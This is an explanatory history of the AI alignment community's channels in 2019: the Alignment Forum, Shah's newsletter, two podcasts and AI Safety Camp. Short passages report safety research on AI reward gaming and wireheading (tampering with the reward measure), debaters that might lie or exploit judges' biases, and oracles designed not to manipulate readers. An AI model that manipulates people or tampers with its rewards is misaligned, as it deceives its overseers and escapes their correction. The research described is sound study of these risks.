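# The AI alignment community's channels in 2019: forum, newsletter, podcasts and training programs

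## The field in 2019 and the AI Alignment Forum

AI alignment is research on making AI systems, especially very capable ones, pursue what people intend. In 2019, perhaps one or two hundred researchers worked on it, most of them in a handful of places. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, worked mainly on the mathematical theory of agents. Stuart Russell led the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at UC Berkeley. DeepMind and OpenAI had safety teams, and Oxford had the Future of Humanity Institute, which Nick Bostrom had founded in 2005. For comparison, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that AI safety, a broader category that includes policy work, had about 1,100 full-time positions six years later, about 600 of them technical.

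In 2019, few universities taught AI alignment, and the field had few, if any, journals of its own. A student far from Berkeley, Oxford or London would usually first learn about alignment online, through a forum, a newsletter or a podcast, and might later apply to a summer program.

The audience of such a channel is fairly easy to count, but it is much harder to learn whether the channel brought anyone into the field. Many readers never meant to work on alignment, and others already did. Some of those who joined later would have done so anyway, through a friend, a supervisor or another website. A channel is therefore best judged by its number of counterfactual entrants, the people who would not have joined the field without it. Nobody can observe what a person would have done otherwise, so the evidence is mostly people's own recollections of why they joined.

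### From a MIRI site to a shared forum

The AI Alignment Forum replaced the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, which MIRI built and ran. *AI Alignment Forum*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, dates the old site to around 2015. The old site hosted highly technical discussion of one line of work, the theory of what an agent is and how it should reason. In *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta* (2018), Raymond Arnold wrote that the site was difficult to maintain and made it hard to bring in new researchers. He also wanted people with other approaches to alignment to join the same conversation.

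Arnold worked on LessWrong, a public discussion site where people had argued about alignment for years. After several months of talks with the MIRI site's team, the LessWrong developers built the new forum on their own software. They announced a beta version on 10 July 2018 and launched the Forum on 29 October. They then closed the MIRI site and moved its posts to the Forum.

The forum's founders wrote at the launch that two decades earlier they might have put their effort into a journal or a conference, but they now thought a forum could do faster and more thorough peer review. In *Welcome & FAQ!* (2021), the site's team listed the advantages: a post goes up immediately, anyone can link to it, and readers' votes spread the work of rating quality across many people. The founders also thought the existing outlets were inadequate, because the safety blogs of OpenAI and DeepMind were not set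 up for researchers to talk to each other, and on sites that did host discussion nobody could be sure what background the readers shared.

Treating votes as a kind of peer review is the weakest part of this case. Readers can vote for a post they value without checking its argument line by line, so the complaint would still apply.

In *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (2018), Oliver Habryka, then LessWrong's lead developer, wrote that a core goal was to make it easier for new people to start technical alignment research. He proposed to do this with better introductory material and easier ways to join the discussion.

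### How the two tiers worked

Arnold had said that open discussion on LessWrong let newcomers get up to speed, but he thought a "semi-private forum" would best serve some of researchers' needs. To serve both groups, the founders ran two sites on one database.

Membership of the Forum was by invitation. Between 50 and 100 people could post and comment there directly, most of them researchers at the main organizations or their collaborators, and the founders said the group would grow slowly. Everything members wrote on the Forum was automatically crossposted to LessWrong, where anyone could reply. The Forum itself showed only what members had written or chosen to let in.

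Any member could promote a comment from LessWrong to the Forum, and the software did so automatically when a member replied to the comment from the Forum. Members could in principle promote posts too, but in practice they suggested a post and one of about eight moderators and administrators promoted it. The writer kept ownership of the promoted text and could respond to members' comments on it.

Promotion also gave the writer a vote in the Forum's own tally of karma, the reputation score that users of both sites earn from other users' votes. LessWrong displayed a main score combining the votes from both sites, with a smaller score beside it from Forum voters alone. The Forum displayed only the score from its own voters. Arnold wanted a separate score because it would come closer to what technical researchers thought. If members often promoted and upvoted someone's work, the system would recommend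 that person to the moderators as a possible member.

One post from the Forum's first spring went through most of these steps. On 16 March 2019, riceissa, a LessWrong user who was not a full member, posted a guide to decision theories, which are formal rules for how an agent should choose. *Comparison of decision theories (with a focus on logical-counterfactual decision theories)* (riceissa, 2019) sorts nine of them by three features: whether the agent picks a single action or a whole policy, whether it revises its beliefs after an observation, and what kind of "what if" reasoning it uses. riceissa claimed no new results, admitted to still learning the basics, and asked for corrections.

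A moderator promoted the guide, and readers offered corrections. Abram Demski of MIRI accepted its three kinds of "what if" reasoning as a fair account of how people talked, but warned that they were loose clusters which researchers could formalize in many ways. He preferred to think of them as two dimensions. Wei Dai, who had devised one of the theories the guide covered, explained to another reader why he favored his own approach over a newer rival. The post now has 80 points on LessWrong and 24 from the Forum.

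Those answers were valuable to a self-taught reader, since very few people in 2019 could have given them. But riceissa had already read the papers and was writing about them, so the exchange is evidence that the Forum could help someone who was already learning, not that it could bring newcomers into the field.

The same user later asked why this post had been promoted when others that seemed more relevant to alignment had not. One moderator admitted to promoting posts "pretty haphazardly" and was not sure of ever having promoted one without already being familiar with it before it went up. This put people without friends in the field at a disadvantage.

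Full membership was no more systematic. In the replies to *How does one get invited to the Alignment Forum*, a moderator acknowledged that for a while nobody had paid active attention to promoting posts or adding users. The moderator said people usually became members by writing good comments on LessWrong that were then promoted, by having done alignment work the moderator already knew and liked, or by attending an event whose participants the team thought should be members.

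### What researchers wanted, and how much they posted

During the beta, the founders surveyed the people they had invited, and 34 answered. One question asked how often they would like to see each kind of content if they saw one post a day, on a scale where 1 meant once a year, 4 meant once every week or two, and 5 meant a third of all posts. New theory in the style of MIRI or CHAI had the highest average, 4.4. Machine-learning work of the kind OpenAI and DeepMind did averaged 4.2, informal debate about research methods 4.1, and typical forecasting of when advanced AI might arrive 2.2.

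The middle of the list matters more for newcomers. Explanations and summaries of earlier research scored 3.7, and discussion of very basic background questions scored 3.3. Respondents wanted such material, but less often than they wanted new results. This is to be expected from people already in the field, and it suggests that the site's team would need to deliberately encourage teaching.

Respondents also predicted their own activity, and their answers totaled 0.99 posts and 3.2 comments a day. The founders jokingly promised to report on everyone's accuracy a year later. No count for 2019 alone seems to be public. The closest figure is the site team's 2021 total of roughly 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments by several hundred researchers since the launch. That is about two posts and nine comments a day, at least double the prediction. But this average covers nearly three years in which the field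 was growing, and the total may include posts imported from older sites, so the first year could well have been much closer to the forecast.

Other numbers help only a little. An open thread that Habryka started on 4 August 2019 drew 96 comments, about as many as the respondents had predicted for the whole Forum in a month, but that count comes from LessWrong and may include comments by outsiders. A secondhand figure in the comments on *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* puts Forum posts and research preprints together at under 20 a year in 2017 and over 400 in 2022. That is hard to reconcile with 2,000 Forum posts in three years unless the two counts used different rules for what to include.

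On the day of the launch, MIRI's *October 2018 Newsletter* (2018) listed new forum posts on cooperation between idealized reasoners, puzzles in decision theory, and a proposed way to measure an AI system's impact on its surroundings. Similar discussions continued through much of 2019, including an argument over whether impact measures could work at all and a contest on "counterfactual oracles", a design for question-answering systems meant to have no incentive to manipulate the people who read their answers. Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like*, from March 2019, was still among the top-voted posts two years later. Rohin Shah of CHAI posted his Alignment Newsletter on the forum, and participants in a MIRI summer program filled the front page on a single writing day in August.

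That same month, MIRI's *August 2019 Newsletter* (2019) called the Forum's recent posts "very good" and pointed to Wei Dai's case for taking part, *Forum participation as a research strategy* (2019). Wei Dai argued that his best ideas had come from commenting on other people's work. He wrote that commenters are pushed to learn missing background because they want to avoid asking stupid questions, and that following many threads lets them carry ideas from one problem to another. He had caught up on counterfactual oracles only because he wanted to enter the contest. He acknowledged that he might be an extreme outlier in finding this so easy.

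Others found it a chore. One contributor who focused on machine learning complained that most of the audience shared assumptions about AI safety, roughly MIRI's, that the contributor did not hold, and thought this would put off other machine-learning researchers even more. Writing comments was also slow. Two participants in a dispute about impact measures switched to private messages and reached an understanding perhaps five times faster. If those reports were typical, the Forum suited newcomers drawn to theory better than those who wanted to train models.

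### The launch sequences as teaching material

The Forum opened with three sequences, or series of posts meant to be read in order. The founders released about one post a day and hoped the sequences would become "a major part" of how people got into alignment research.

*Embedded Agency*, by Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, introduced MIRI's research. In standard theory, an agent stands outside its environment, like a person playing a video game. Garrabrant and Demski asked what changes when the agent is part of the world it reasons about, made of the same stuff and too small to hold a full model of it. They also drew an illustrated version. *Value Learning*, which Rohin Shah partly wrote and partly compiled, covered how a machine could learn what people want from what they do, and why their mistakes make this hard. Christiano's *Iterated Amplification* described a training scheme in which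 a person works with several copies of an AI system to answer questions that the person could not answer alone. Developers then train a new system to give those answers directly, and repeat the cycle with the better system.

These were three quite different ideas of the problem, and a newcomer who read all of them would have had a fair picture of the field's disagreements. It is less clear how well they taught. One reader who arrived in late 2021 followed the site's reading advice literally, starting at the top of the list with the illustrated *Embedded Agency*. The reader found it a confusing introduction, though they came to appreciate it later, and for a while they did not know that there was anything else important to read. They called this "one data point", and other accounts are hard to find. By 2021 the site's team had added Richard Ngo's *AGI Safety from First Principles*, a more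 general starting point, to the recommended list.

### The critics

A LessWrong user raised the first objection in the comments on the beta announcement. The user hated the "explicit status stratification" of marking approved people's posts and votes with a special symbol, and asked the developers to at least hide it. Others liked being able to filter the site by group.

In 2021, a machine-learning researcher who had co-written a large review of interpretability research published a longer complaint, *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*. It describes how the researcher applied three times and was eventually refused after a "long and opaque process". The rules it concerned had been in place since the forum's launch, so they also applied in 2019.

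In the discussion that followed, a site administrator replied that almost all the researchers the founders consulted had said they would not take part in an open forum, because most open forums are bad. Restricted membership was nearly the whole appeal for them. Members acted as curators who could promote other people's work, and most people with posts on the Forum were not members. The team kept applications on file for the next round of invitations and did not normally reply to them, which the administrator agreed they should have made clearer. Submission queues and trial memberships would have taken more time than the moderators had. The administrator also argued against a fully separate site, because earlier alignment forums had mostly failed to attract enough regular users, which LessWrong already had.

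The administrator and the critic at first argued different points about academia. The administrator said that closed discussion is normal in most disciplines, and that the Forum had made more of the field's conversation public. The critic replied that outsiders could read the discussion but could not easily join it. Anyone may submit a paper to a conference, and the critic had found it easier to get a safety paper into one than to get a post onto the Forum. An outsider could only post on LessWrong and hope the post reached the Forum. The critic also worried about the Forum's reputation, because academics would balk at a safety forum they could reach only through a website about rationality. The administrator agreed that this was a real drawback and said the founders had discussed and accepted it.

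I think most readers of the exchange would say the critic has the better argument about access and the administrator has the better argument about survival.

The site's team soon moved closer to the critic's position on access. From August 2021, non-members could submit work directly to the Forum, an option they did not have in 2019. They would get a decision within three days and at least one sentence explaining any refusal.

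The other standing complaint was that posts received too little review, and the founders largely agreed. In *Review AI Alignment posts...*, which asked readers to try reviewing, a site administrator reported that many people in the field, including Shah, wanted more of a review process. The administrator saw the value but had held off on creating an official one because the field had not settled on its basic concepts, which made it hard to set shared standards of quality, and because there was no time to run the process well.

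### The Forum in 2026 and a planned journal

The Forum still runs alongside LessWrong on the same software, but it has become a smaller part of the field as the field has grown. One administrator later recalled that when the Forum opened, basically everyone in alignment had read LessWrong's founding essays. That is no longer true, and the administrator came to wish that alignment researchers had another forum to go to.

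Some of them are now building the kind of institution the founders passed over in 2018. *An Alignment Journal features and policies* (2026), by the team behind a new Alignment Journal, described feedback on online forums as "extremely uneven" and said that all but the most popular work often lacks deep expert review. The team has a journal to promote, but the Forum's own administrators had heard much the same. The team also noted that universities give experts little credit for informal reviewing.

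By September 2026 the journal had eight senior editors, seven advisors (including Christiano) and philanthropic funding for its first year. According to *The Alignment Journal organization personnel and scope* (2026), which the journal's staff posted on the Forum, the editors want claims that would still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared. Theorems qualify, and so do failed attempts at formalization if the author can explain why they failed. Synthesis can qualify without new results, but the editors will normally reject surveys that lack depth and agenda essays without a strong technical or conceptual contribution. The journal began with invited papers, and its staff planned to open submissions to everyone in October 2026.

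## Rohin Shah's newsletter and the two podcast series

Many researchers published in academic papers or on company blogs in 2019 instead of on the Forum, so people who read only the Forum missed much of the field's work. Rohin Shah, a PhD student at CHAI, summarized work from all three in his Alignment Newsletter, which he emailed out, usually once a week. It soon had several times more subscribers than the Forum had members.

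### From a CHAI reading list to a public newsletter

The newsletter began at a CHAI seminar, where someone suggested that members take turns finding and sharing new papers. Shah already collected papers for himself, so he offered to do it alone, as he recalled in *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* (2019). To save his colleagues time, he added a short summary of each paper and said when it would be worth reading. He tested the format inside CHAI for almost two months and sent the first public issue on 9 April 2018.

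Shah described himself as someone who maintained a giant spreadsheet of alignment papers and happened to email out the changes every week. He found papers through blogs, Twitter, other newsletters and a website for browsing research preprints. For each one he added a row with a category, usually a summary, and often an opinion. A script turned the new rows into an email and stopped with an error if a row had an opinion but no summary. Richard Ngo and Dan Hendrycks began writing some of the summaries in the autumn of 2018.

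Shah wanted his longer summaries to be more useful than a paper's own abstract, introduction and conclusion. His opinion followed under its own label. He thought the opinions were probably the key feature, because people who write papers tend to believe their ideas are important, while a researcher who didn't do the work can put the results in context. That context was especially useful to newcomers, who often had no supervisor to tell them which papers mattered.

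The public opinions were rarely harsh. Shah put his strong criticisms in a private version for CHAI, and the script removed them from the public one. He estimated that if he disliked a piece of work, there was about a 90% chance that talking to its authors would improve his view of it. He also didn't want to alienate people or spread a mistaken verdict through a small field. He accepted that holding back could leave readers with wrong impressions, but he thought the Forum and private conversations were better places for disagreement. A newcomer who read only the newsletter would therefore have learned what researchers were doing, but less about which work their colleagues thought was weak.

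### Who the subscribers were

By April 2019 the newsletter had 889 subscribers. Just over 50% of them opened a typical issue, and 10 to 15% clicked on a link. Other people read it on LessWrong or the Forum. Shah had not advertised it since the launch, but subscriptions rose by 112 in the week Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, recommended it on Twitter.

Shah did not know who most of the subscribers were. He estimated that safety and policy researchers would account for only 100 to 200 of them, even if nearly all such researchers had subscribed. So he picked 25 subscribers at random and looked them up. He had met eight and heard of two more. Of the 25, six were researchers with no obvious public interest in existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. Four belonged to the community that works on such risks, three were students, three were other people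 interested in AI and existential risk, two were AI researchers sympathetic to the concern, and two were involved with AI startups. He could not easily find the remaining five.

Scaling up from three students in a sample of 25 gives about 107 among all 889 subscribers, but with such a small sample the real number could easily be anywhere from 25 to 275. A bigger problem for Shah was that he could look up a stranger's job but not their reason for subscribing. A researcher who had shown no public interest in existential risk might have been thinking about changing fields or just wanted interesting papers.

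One reader estimated the audience from the size of the effective altruism movement, which tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. The reader guessed that the movement had about 10,000 members. In a survey of the movement, about 16% considered AI risk a top priority. If half of those were considering a career in the field, that would make nearly 1,000 people, close to the number of subscribers. Shah found this roughly plausible, but from his own experience he would have guessed that only 100 to 200 people were trying to enter the field. Since the reader guessed most of the inputs, the match with the subscriber count is weak evidence about the audience.

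### Benefits, costs and information cascades

Shah named three main benefits of the newsletter. It could keep technical researchers up to date on work outside their specialty, help junior people build knowledge without a mentor, and improve the reputation of the field, CHAI and Shah himself. He thought the first was the most important but the most uncertain. He was fairly confident only about the benefit to reputation, which he said would not have been worth his time on its own.

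Each issue took 15 to 20 hours of work, including two to five hours from Ngo and Hendrycks. Shah spent 700 to 800 hours on the newsletter in its first year. Without it, he would have spent 300 to 400 fewer hours reading and summarizing papers. He still guessed that the newsletter was worth it, mostly because people in the field kept thanking him.

Comments on the retrospective offer some support for the second benefit. A second-year college student who had attended AI safety meetings on campus was slowly building knowledge by looking up whatever was unclear in the summaries. The student also found the newsletter reassuring and inspiring, even when they only had time to skim it. Another reader wasn't seriously involved in AI research but planned to go back through the archive if that changed in a few years. Both were already interested in the subject, so their comments suggest that the newsletter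 helped people stay interested and learn more, not that it recruited them.

Not counting one colleague at CHAI, readers commented on the newsletter's content only about once every three or four weeks. One reader explained that few people would see a comment on a newsletter, and that correcting Shah was less urgent because he avoided strong negative opinions.

The silence made it harder to rule out the one harm Shah took seriously, an information cascade, in which a belief spreads because people copy one another instead of checking it. Nearly everyone in the field read the newsletter, so they might all pick up the same claim from it and then treat each other's agreement as further evidence.

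Shah was not very worried. He thought each issue contained too many ideas for any one of them to catch on, so the only danger came from big themes he repeated often. His main example was his opposition to the picture of AI risk associated with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, but that picture was still common among researchers after a year of newsletters.

One reader agreed that the risk was low, because the newsletter clearly separated Shah's opinions from the views of the papers' authors. Shah replied that journalism has the same feature and people still uncritically accept what journalists write. The reader also suggested having two contributors write different opinions of the same paper, which would show people that they needed to judge it for themselves.

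Shah's reassurance applied mainly to established researchers, who had their own views and colleagues to argue with. A student learning the field from the newsletter had much less to check it against, so I think the risk was probably greater for newcomers.

### New writers in 2019, and the newsletter since then

In the summer of 2019 Shah had other work that seemed more important, and the newsletter came out only every two weeks. On 21 August, in *Call for contributors to the Alignment Newsletter* (2019), he said he had a backlog of more than 100 articles and asked for people who would each write at least 20 summaries. He also thought he had become worse at seeing other people's work from their point of view as his own beliefs settled, and he hoped more writers would bring a wider range of opinions.

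This was also a small way into the field. Applicants needed basic familiarity with AI safety arguments, some knowledge of the topic they wanted to cover, and a sample summary. They would practice reading papers and perhaps receive pay and some feedback from Shah on the ideas.

By late September there were eight active summarizers, and everyone who helped could choose to be paid, according to CHAI's *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019). Georg Arndt took over the publishing work. The newsletter went back to weekly issues, and Shah found the six new contributors easier to train than he had expected. Most wrote a fair number of good summaries and then gradually stopped contributing, so by 2021 he was again writing most of the newsletter himself.

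The newsletter had 2,443 subscribers by April 2021. The share who opened an issue had fallen to about 39%, but the number who did had grown from 450 to roughly 950 in two years. Shah had become more selective, choosing papers that fit his own understanding of alignment, and he warned readers that the newsletter was no longer as good an overview of the field. When he surveyed readers that year, they most often mentioned keeping up with research as a benefit. He received only 66 responses, and people already in the field were more likely to answer than the typical reader.

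The newsletter has since gone quiet, though Shah doesn't seem to have formally ended it. It had over 2,600 subscribers in May 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Alignment Newsletter* entry, and Shah had moved to DeepMind by then. In issue 172, that July, he apologized for a long gap and said he was "a bit tired of writing it". Issue 173 followed on 21 July 2022, and in June 2026 it was still the latest one on My Podcast Data's *Alignment Newsletter Podcast* page, which tracks the audio edition.

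### The AI Alignment Podcast

The newsletter assumed that readers knew the field's jargon, but Lucas Perry would stop to ask what something meant during his long interviews on the AI Alignment Podcast. He started the podcast in April 2018 at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI and other powerful technologies.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* had 13 episodes in 2019. In *On the Governance of AI with Jade Leung* (2019), Perry divided the subject into technical research, governance and ethics. By that division, eight of the year's episodes were mainly technical, three were about governance, and two about philosophy and the mind.

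| Kind | Date in 2019 | Guest | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 17 January | Dylan Hadfield-Menell | Machines that learn a person's goals by cooperating with them |
| Technical | 30 January | El Mahdi El Mhamdi | Poisoning and distributed machine learning |
| Technical | 6 March | Geoffrey Irving | Alignment through debate |
| Technical | 11 and 25 April | Rohin Shah | Overview of technical alignment, in two parts |
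| Technical | 17 September | Stuart Armstrong | Turning a person's preferences into a utility function |
| Technical | 8 October | Stuart Russell | His book *Human Compatible* |
| Technical | 16 December | Jan Leike | Safety work at DeepMind |
| Governance | 22 July | Jade Leung | Companies, governments and AI |
| Governance | 16 August | Jeffrey Ding | China's AI ambitions |
| Governance | 15 November | Wendell Wallach | Machine ethics and AI governance |
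| Philosophy | 21 February | Joshua Greene | Human cognition and intelligence |
| Philosophy | 23 May | Mike Johnson and Andrés Gómez Emilsson | Consciousness |

In the March interview, Irving, who worked on safety at OpenAI, explained a training method that Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) had proposed in *AI safety via debate*. The method is meant to help people judge an AI system's answers to questions that are too hard for them. Two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns criticizing each other's answers. A person reads the debate and picks the system that gave the most useful true information. Developers train a model to predict these verdicts and then train the debaters to win.

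In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving illustrated debate with an experiment on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a simple program that had learned to recognize digits from only a few pixels, which it did badly. One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one it had chosen in advance. They took turns showing the judge one pixel at a time, for about six rounds. The honest debater won a large majority of the games, so the judge did better than it would have with randomly chosen pixels.

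Debates about real questions would have to be in ordinary language. Irving described one between two people who knew quantum computing, with a judge who didn't. The debaters argued over whether quantum computers could quickly solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check. If one falsely said yes, the other could press them to name a method and then defend its details, until the dispute came down to a piece of algebra that the judge could check. Debate depends on lying being harder than exposing a lie.

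Perry asked whether the debaters might learn to exploit people's biases. Irving agreed that human flaws were the most important reason for concern. In one informal trial, the judge had misunderstood the question from the start, which made the honest side's case much harder. A debater might also be too weak to find the one fact that would refute a false claim. Debate was also poorly suited to judgments based on patterns in a lot of data, such as a feeling that it will rain tomorrow.

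Irving wanted to test debate on people before AI systems could do it well, but nobody on the project had experience running such experiments. He said the field needed social scientists and ended by mentioning that OpenAI was hiring. A psychologist listening would have learned of a specific gap in alignment research they could fill. The newsletter's summaries rarely identified such gaps.

It is unclear whether any psychologists listened to the series. Perry ran a listener survey that summer and said he had read all the comments, but neither the results nor any audience figures seem to be public. In late 2019 he also took over the institute's main podcast, as Kumar (2019) reported in *FLI October, 2019 Newsletter*. The alignment series ran until September 2020, and its episodes are now in the main podcast's archive.

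### 80,000 Hours and its evidence of impact

80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that helps people move into careers tackling what its staff consider the world's most pressing problems. Unlike Perry's series, its podcast was part of a larger career service. Listeners could also browse the organization's job board or apply to speak to an adviser. *EA Organization Updates August 2019* (2019) reports that the board gained about 150 openings across all causes in one month.

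The 80,000 Hours podcast covered AI among other subjects. In the first half of 2019 its guests included OpenAI staff and Pushmeet Kohli of DeepMind, who talked about building reliable AI systems and how to succeed in the field. An interview with Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, came out on 17 July and covered emerging technology, national security and China. An interview with Paul Christiano followed on 5 August, on topics from computing power to sending messages to the distant future. According to *EA Organization Updates December 2019* (2019), the most popular episode up to that December was a conversation of more than four and a half hours with the philosopher David Chalmers about consciousness.

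The closest public audience figures predate 2019. 80,000 Hours reported nearly 12,000 podcast subscribers and an average of 10,300 downloads a week. That is more than ten times the newsletter's mailing list, but the two are hard to compare because downloads include automatic ones, bots, and people who listen for only a few seconds, and many of the subscribers would have had little interest in AI. The podcast is still running, and My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of 80,000 Hours Podcast* lists 290 episodes.

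80,000 Hours did more than the other channels to measure whether it changed careers. Its staff counted "plan changes", cases where they believed their help had led someone to take a more valuable path, and graded each by estimated importance. *80,000 Hours 2018 annual review* (2019) lists more than 130 "rated-10" changes recorded by the end of 2018. During 2018, the staff also decided to focus on producing more "rated-100" changes, which involved larger moves into more senior positions.

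The growth did not last. Benjamin Todd, who ran 80,000 Hours, thought it had produced fewer plan changes in 2018 or 2019 than in 2017, despite a larger budget. His leading guess was that it had reached a new audience between 2015 and 2017 and had already helped the people who were easiest to help (Todd, 2021, *80,000 Hours Annual Review*). In 2020 the staff recorded 188 more plan changes that met their standard criteria, and a net 11 in the top category.

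These figures are closer to a count of counterfactual entrants than anything Shah or Perry had, but they cover every cause and every service, so the totals don't show how many people joined AI alignment because of the podcast. The staff were also judging their own work, and donors were an important audience. 80,000 Hours (2020) delayed publishing its 2019 review until some of its largest donors had responded.

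Outside surveys avoid some of these problems. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* asked people in effective altruism what had most influenced their ability to have a positive impact. The most common answers were personal contact with other members of the movement, the 80,000 Hours website, the charity evaluator GiveWell, and local groups. But anyone in the movement could respond, so most respondents did not work on AI, and the 80,000 Hours answer referred to its website, not its podcast.

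Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety, surveyed a more relevant group of about 200 people between September and November 2020. Most of them did or were interested in "longtermist" work, which aims to improve the long-run future and includes reducing risks from AI. Open Philanthropy wanted to know which programs had helped them, so that it could make better grants. It asked "What was important in your journey towards longtermist priority work?" in several ways, which made the results less dependent on the wording of any one question.

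The survey was by invitation only, and most invitations went to people the funder's staff or advisers already knew or thought promising. It left out most of those who had listened to a podcast or read the newsletter and then done something else, so it could not show how often these channels led to a career. It was also too early to provide much evidence about 2019, because someone who first heard about alignment that year might not have come to the funder's attention by the following autumn.

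## AI Safety Camp and its record in producing researchers

Reading the Forum or listening to a podcast could persuade someone to work on alignment, but it couldn't give them practice at research. People usually get that practice from a supervisor, and the field had far more interested newcomers than experts with time to train them. AI Safety Camp tried to train newcomers with less of the experts' time by putting them in small teams and asking experts only for occasional advice.

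Linda Linsefors came up with the idea in late 2017, when she was looking for people to do research with. She discussed it at an effective altruism conference in London, and a group of volunteers soon formed to organize a camp on the Spanish island of Gran Canaria in April 2018.

### How the first camp worked

Thirty-two people applied, according to Linsefors. The organizers interviewed the applicants and accepted 25, of whom 21 could come. (A fact sheet the organizers compiled later has slightly different numbers.) Participants suggested research topics, said which they preferred, and formed five teams around the most popular.

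The teams then spent about six weeks preparing online. Some divided up the reading, and others wrote proposals and got comments from senior researchers. This left most of the ten days on the island for research. The teams presented their ideas on the fourth day, rested on the seventh, and presented their results on the tenth. The whole camp cost €11,572, or less than €600 a person.

Even this format needed some help from experts, many of whom were slow to answer emails. If the organizers waited until the teams had chosen topics, replies might come too late to be useful, but writing earlier would mean contacting people who specialized in something else.

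The camp was for people who already thought alignment was important, and the organizers deliberately did not try to convince anyone else. A month afterward, they reported that at least two participants had changed their career plans toward AI safety. Eight more said they had become more motivated or more confident about research. Many of the others were already junior researchers or had made up their minds before they came, so probably few of the 21 participants entered the field because of the camp.

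### One project from camp to publication

A second camp took place near Prague that October. In feedback that AI Safety Camp collected from 21 participants, the retreat averaged 4.48 out of 5, but the online preparation averaged 3.33 and the process for generating topics 3.19. One participant had expected more support from senior researchers. Another told prospective campers to expect "presentable, but not publishable results".

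One of the Prague teams, Jason Mancuso, Tomasz Kisielewski, David Lindner and Alok Singh, did publish its work, which was on a problem in reinforcement learning, a method in which an AI system learns by trying to collect as much reward as it can. If a faulty sensor reports a huge reward in one corner of a room, the system will learn to go there and stay, even if it does nothing useful. The team thought such errors might be easy to spot if the true reward changes only gradually from one situation to the next. A sudden spike is then probably a fault, and an algorithm can learn to ignore it.

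The team wrote software to experiment with the problem, then wrote a paper, *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of an agent that moves between situations and collects rewards. According to AI Safety Camp's list of project results, the team presented the paper at an AI safety workshop at IJCAI, a large AI conference. dblp's *AISafety@IJCAI 2019* (2019) lists the workshop in Macao on 11 and 12 August 2019, ten months after the camp.

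Other projects took much longer. A team from the first camp, in Gran Canaria, combined reinforcement learning with decision theory and got its paper into NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, in 2021. It may be the first camp's best paper, but a review of the camp's papers in 2019 would not have included it.

### The 2019 camp in Madrid

The third camp ran in Madrid from 26 April to 5 May 2019. AI Safety Camp's fact sheet records 69 applicants, 45 interviews and 40 acceptances. Twenty-eight people joined, in nine teams, and the camp cost about €21,000. Seven of the 40 people accepted were organizers, and five of those had attended an earlier camp, so there were probably fewer than 28 newcomers.

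Lindner, one of the organizers who took part, joined a team that wrote about AI safety via debate, the training method Geoffrey Irving had explained on the AI Alignment Podcast that March. Another team categorized kinds of wireheading, in which an agent gets more reward by tampering with whatever measures the reward, and presented a poster at the same workshop in Macao. A third built a mathematical model of cooperation, and a fourth studied which parts of its input a reinforcement-learning agent pays attention to. The other five teams have no entry in the camp's list of results, though the list depends on people adding their own work.

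Participants rated the camp 4.46 out of 5. The organizers were less satisfied and later called it "probably our least well-organised edition". More advanced participants had mixed opinions, and one experienced researcher and organizer concluded that the camp was "on the edge of fundable".

### Other programs that year

Some of the camp's organizers tried to fix the shortage of expert advice with the AI Safety Research Program (AISRP), which ran from October 2019 to March 2020. The program accepted 20 of 44 applicants and began with a workshop near Oxford, where participants could discuss their ideas with researchers before choosing a project. Ten senior researchers gave talks and feedback there, according to AISRP. Participants then formed six teams, which had two weeks to finish their proposals and ten weeks to work remotely. The teams met again for an eight-day retreat near Prague, and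 each drafted a technical report.

Linsefors ran a smaller event, a four-day workshop in August at the EA Hotel in Blackpool, England, which gave researchers free accommodation (Linsefors, 2019, *Learning-by-doing AI Safety Research workshop*). The workshop filled up, and she planned a second one for the autumn. The hotel also hosted an unconference in August, where participants decided the program themselves.

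An online course might have reached more people than any of these events, but RAISE, the main attempt to build one, shut down in 2019.

### What the Long-Term Future Fund paid for

Much of the money for these programs came from the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker in the effective altruism movement. In 2019 it made three grants for the camp and its offshoots, totaling $95,000, about 5% of what it gave out that year. It also paid a few people to study on their own, including Orpheus Lummis, who received $10,000 to learn modern AI techniques before starting a PhD.

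Oliver Habryka, a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund and the LessWrong developer who had helped launch the Forum, explained in the fund's *April 2019* (2019) why it had given $25,000 to the Madrid camp. Past participants had said broadly good things about the camps, and people in Europe had few other chances to work on alignment. But Habryka wasn't sure of having seen any significant results from earlier camps, and saw a risk that conflicts between participants would drive good people away or that a mediocre camp would become the center of alignment research in Europe.

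By the summer Habryka had little more evidence to judge by. The Long-Term Future Fund gave $41,000 for what became the AI Safety Research Program, and in the fund's *August 2019* (2019) Habryka called it the most uncertain grant he had recommended that round. He worried mainly about mentorship, because every team at the second camp had produced something but he could find no sign that alignment researchers had commented on any of it. The plan to bring researchers to the opening workshop made him more favorable to the grant.

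After approving the grant, Habryka learned that some of the feedback about the camp had been about a summer school with some of the same organizers. He wrote that he would not fund another camp without investigating much more carefully. The Long-Term Future Fund (2019) gave another $29,000 in November, for "AI Safety Camp #5". This was probably the camp planned for Toronto in 2020, where the fund was to pay for room and board. The organizers moved it online and counted it as their fourth.

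The organizers told the fund they would survey past participants later in 2019. Linsefors later said they had always been too short-staffed for a proper follow-up study.

### Counting the researchers

The camp's organizers eventually paid Arb Research, a consultancy, $10,000 to assess the program. Holton and Yagudin published the assessment in January 2024. They focused on how many new researchers the camp had produced, because they thought such a short program was unlikely to have much lasting effect on people already in the field.

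Twenty-four of the 249 people who had attended any AI Safety Camp answered a survey, a response rate of about 10%. Four said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research, and eight more said it had nudged them in a direction they were already going. The first four make up 17% of respondents, but people with strong feelings about a program are more likely to answer a survey about it. If the camp had been pivotal for none of the people who didn't reply, the rate would be four out of 249, or 1.6%.

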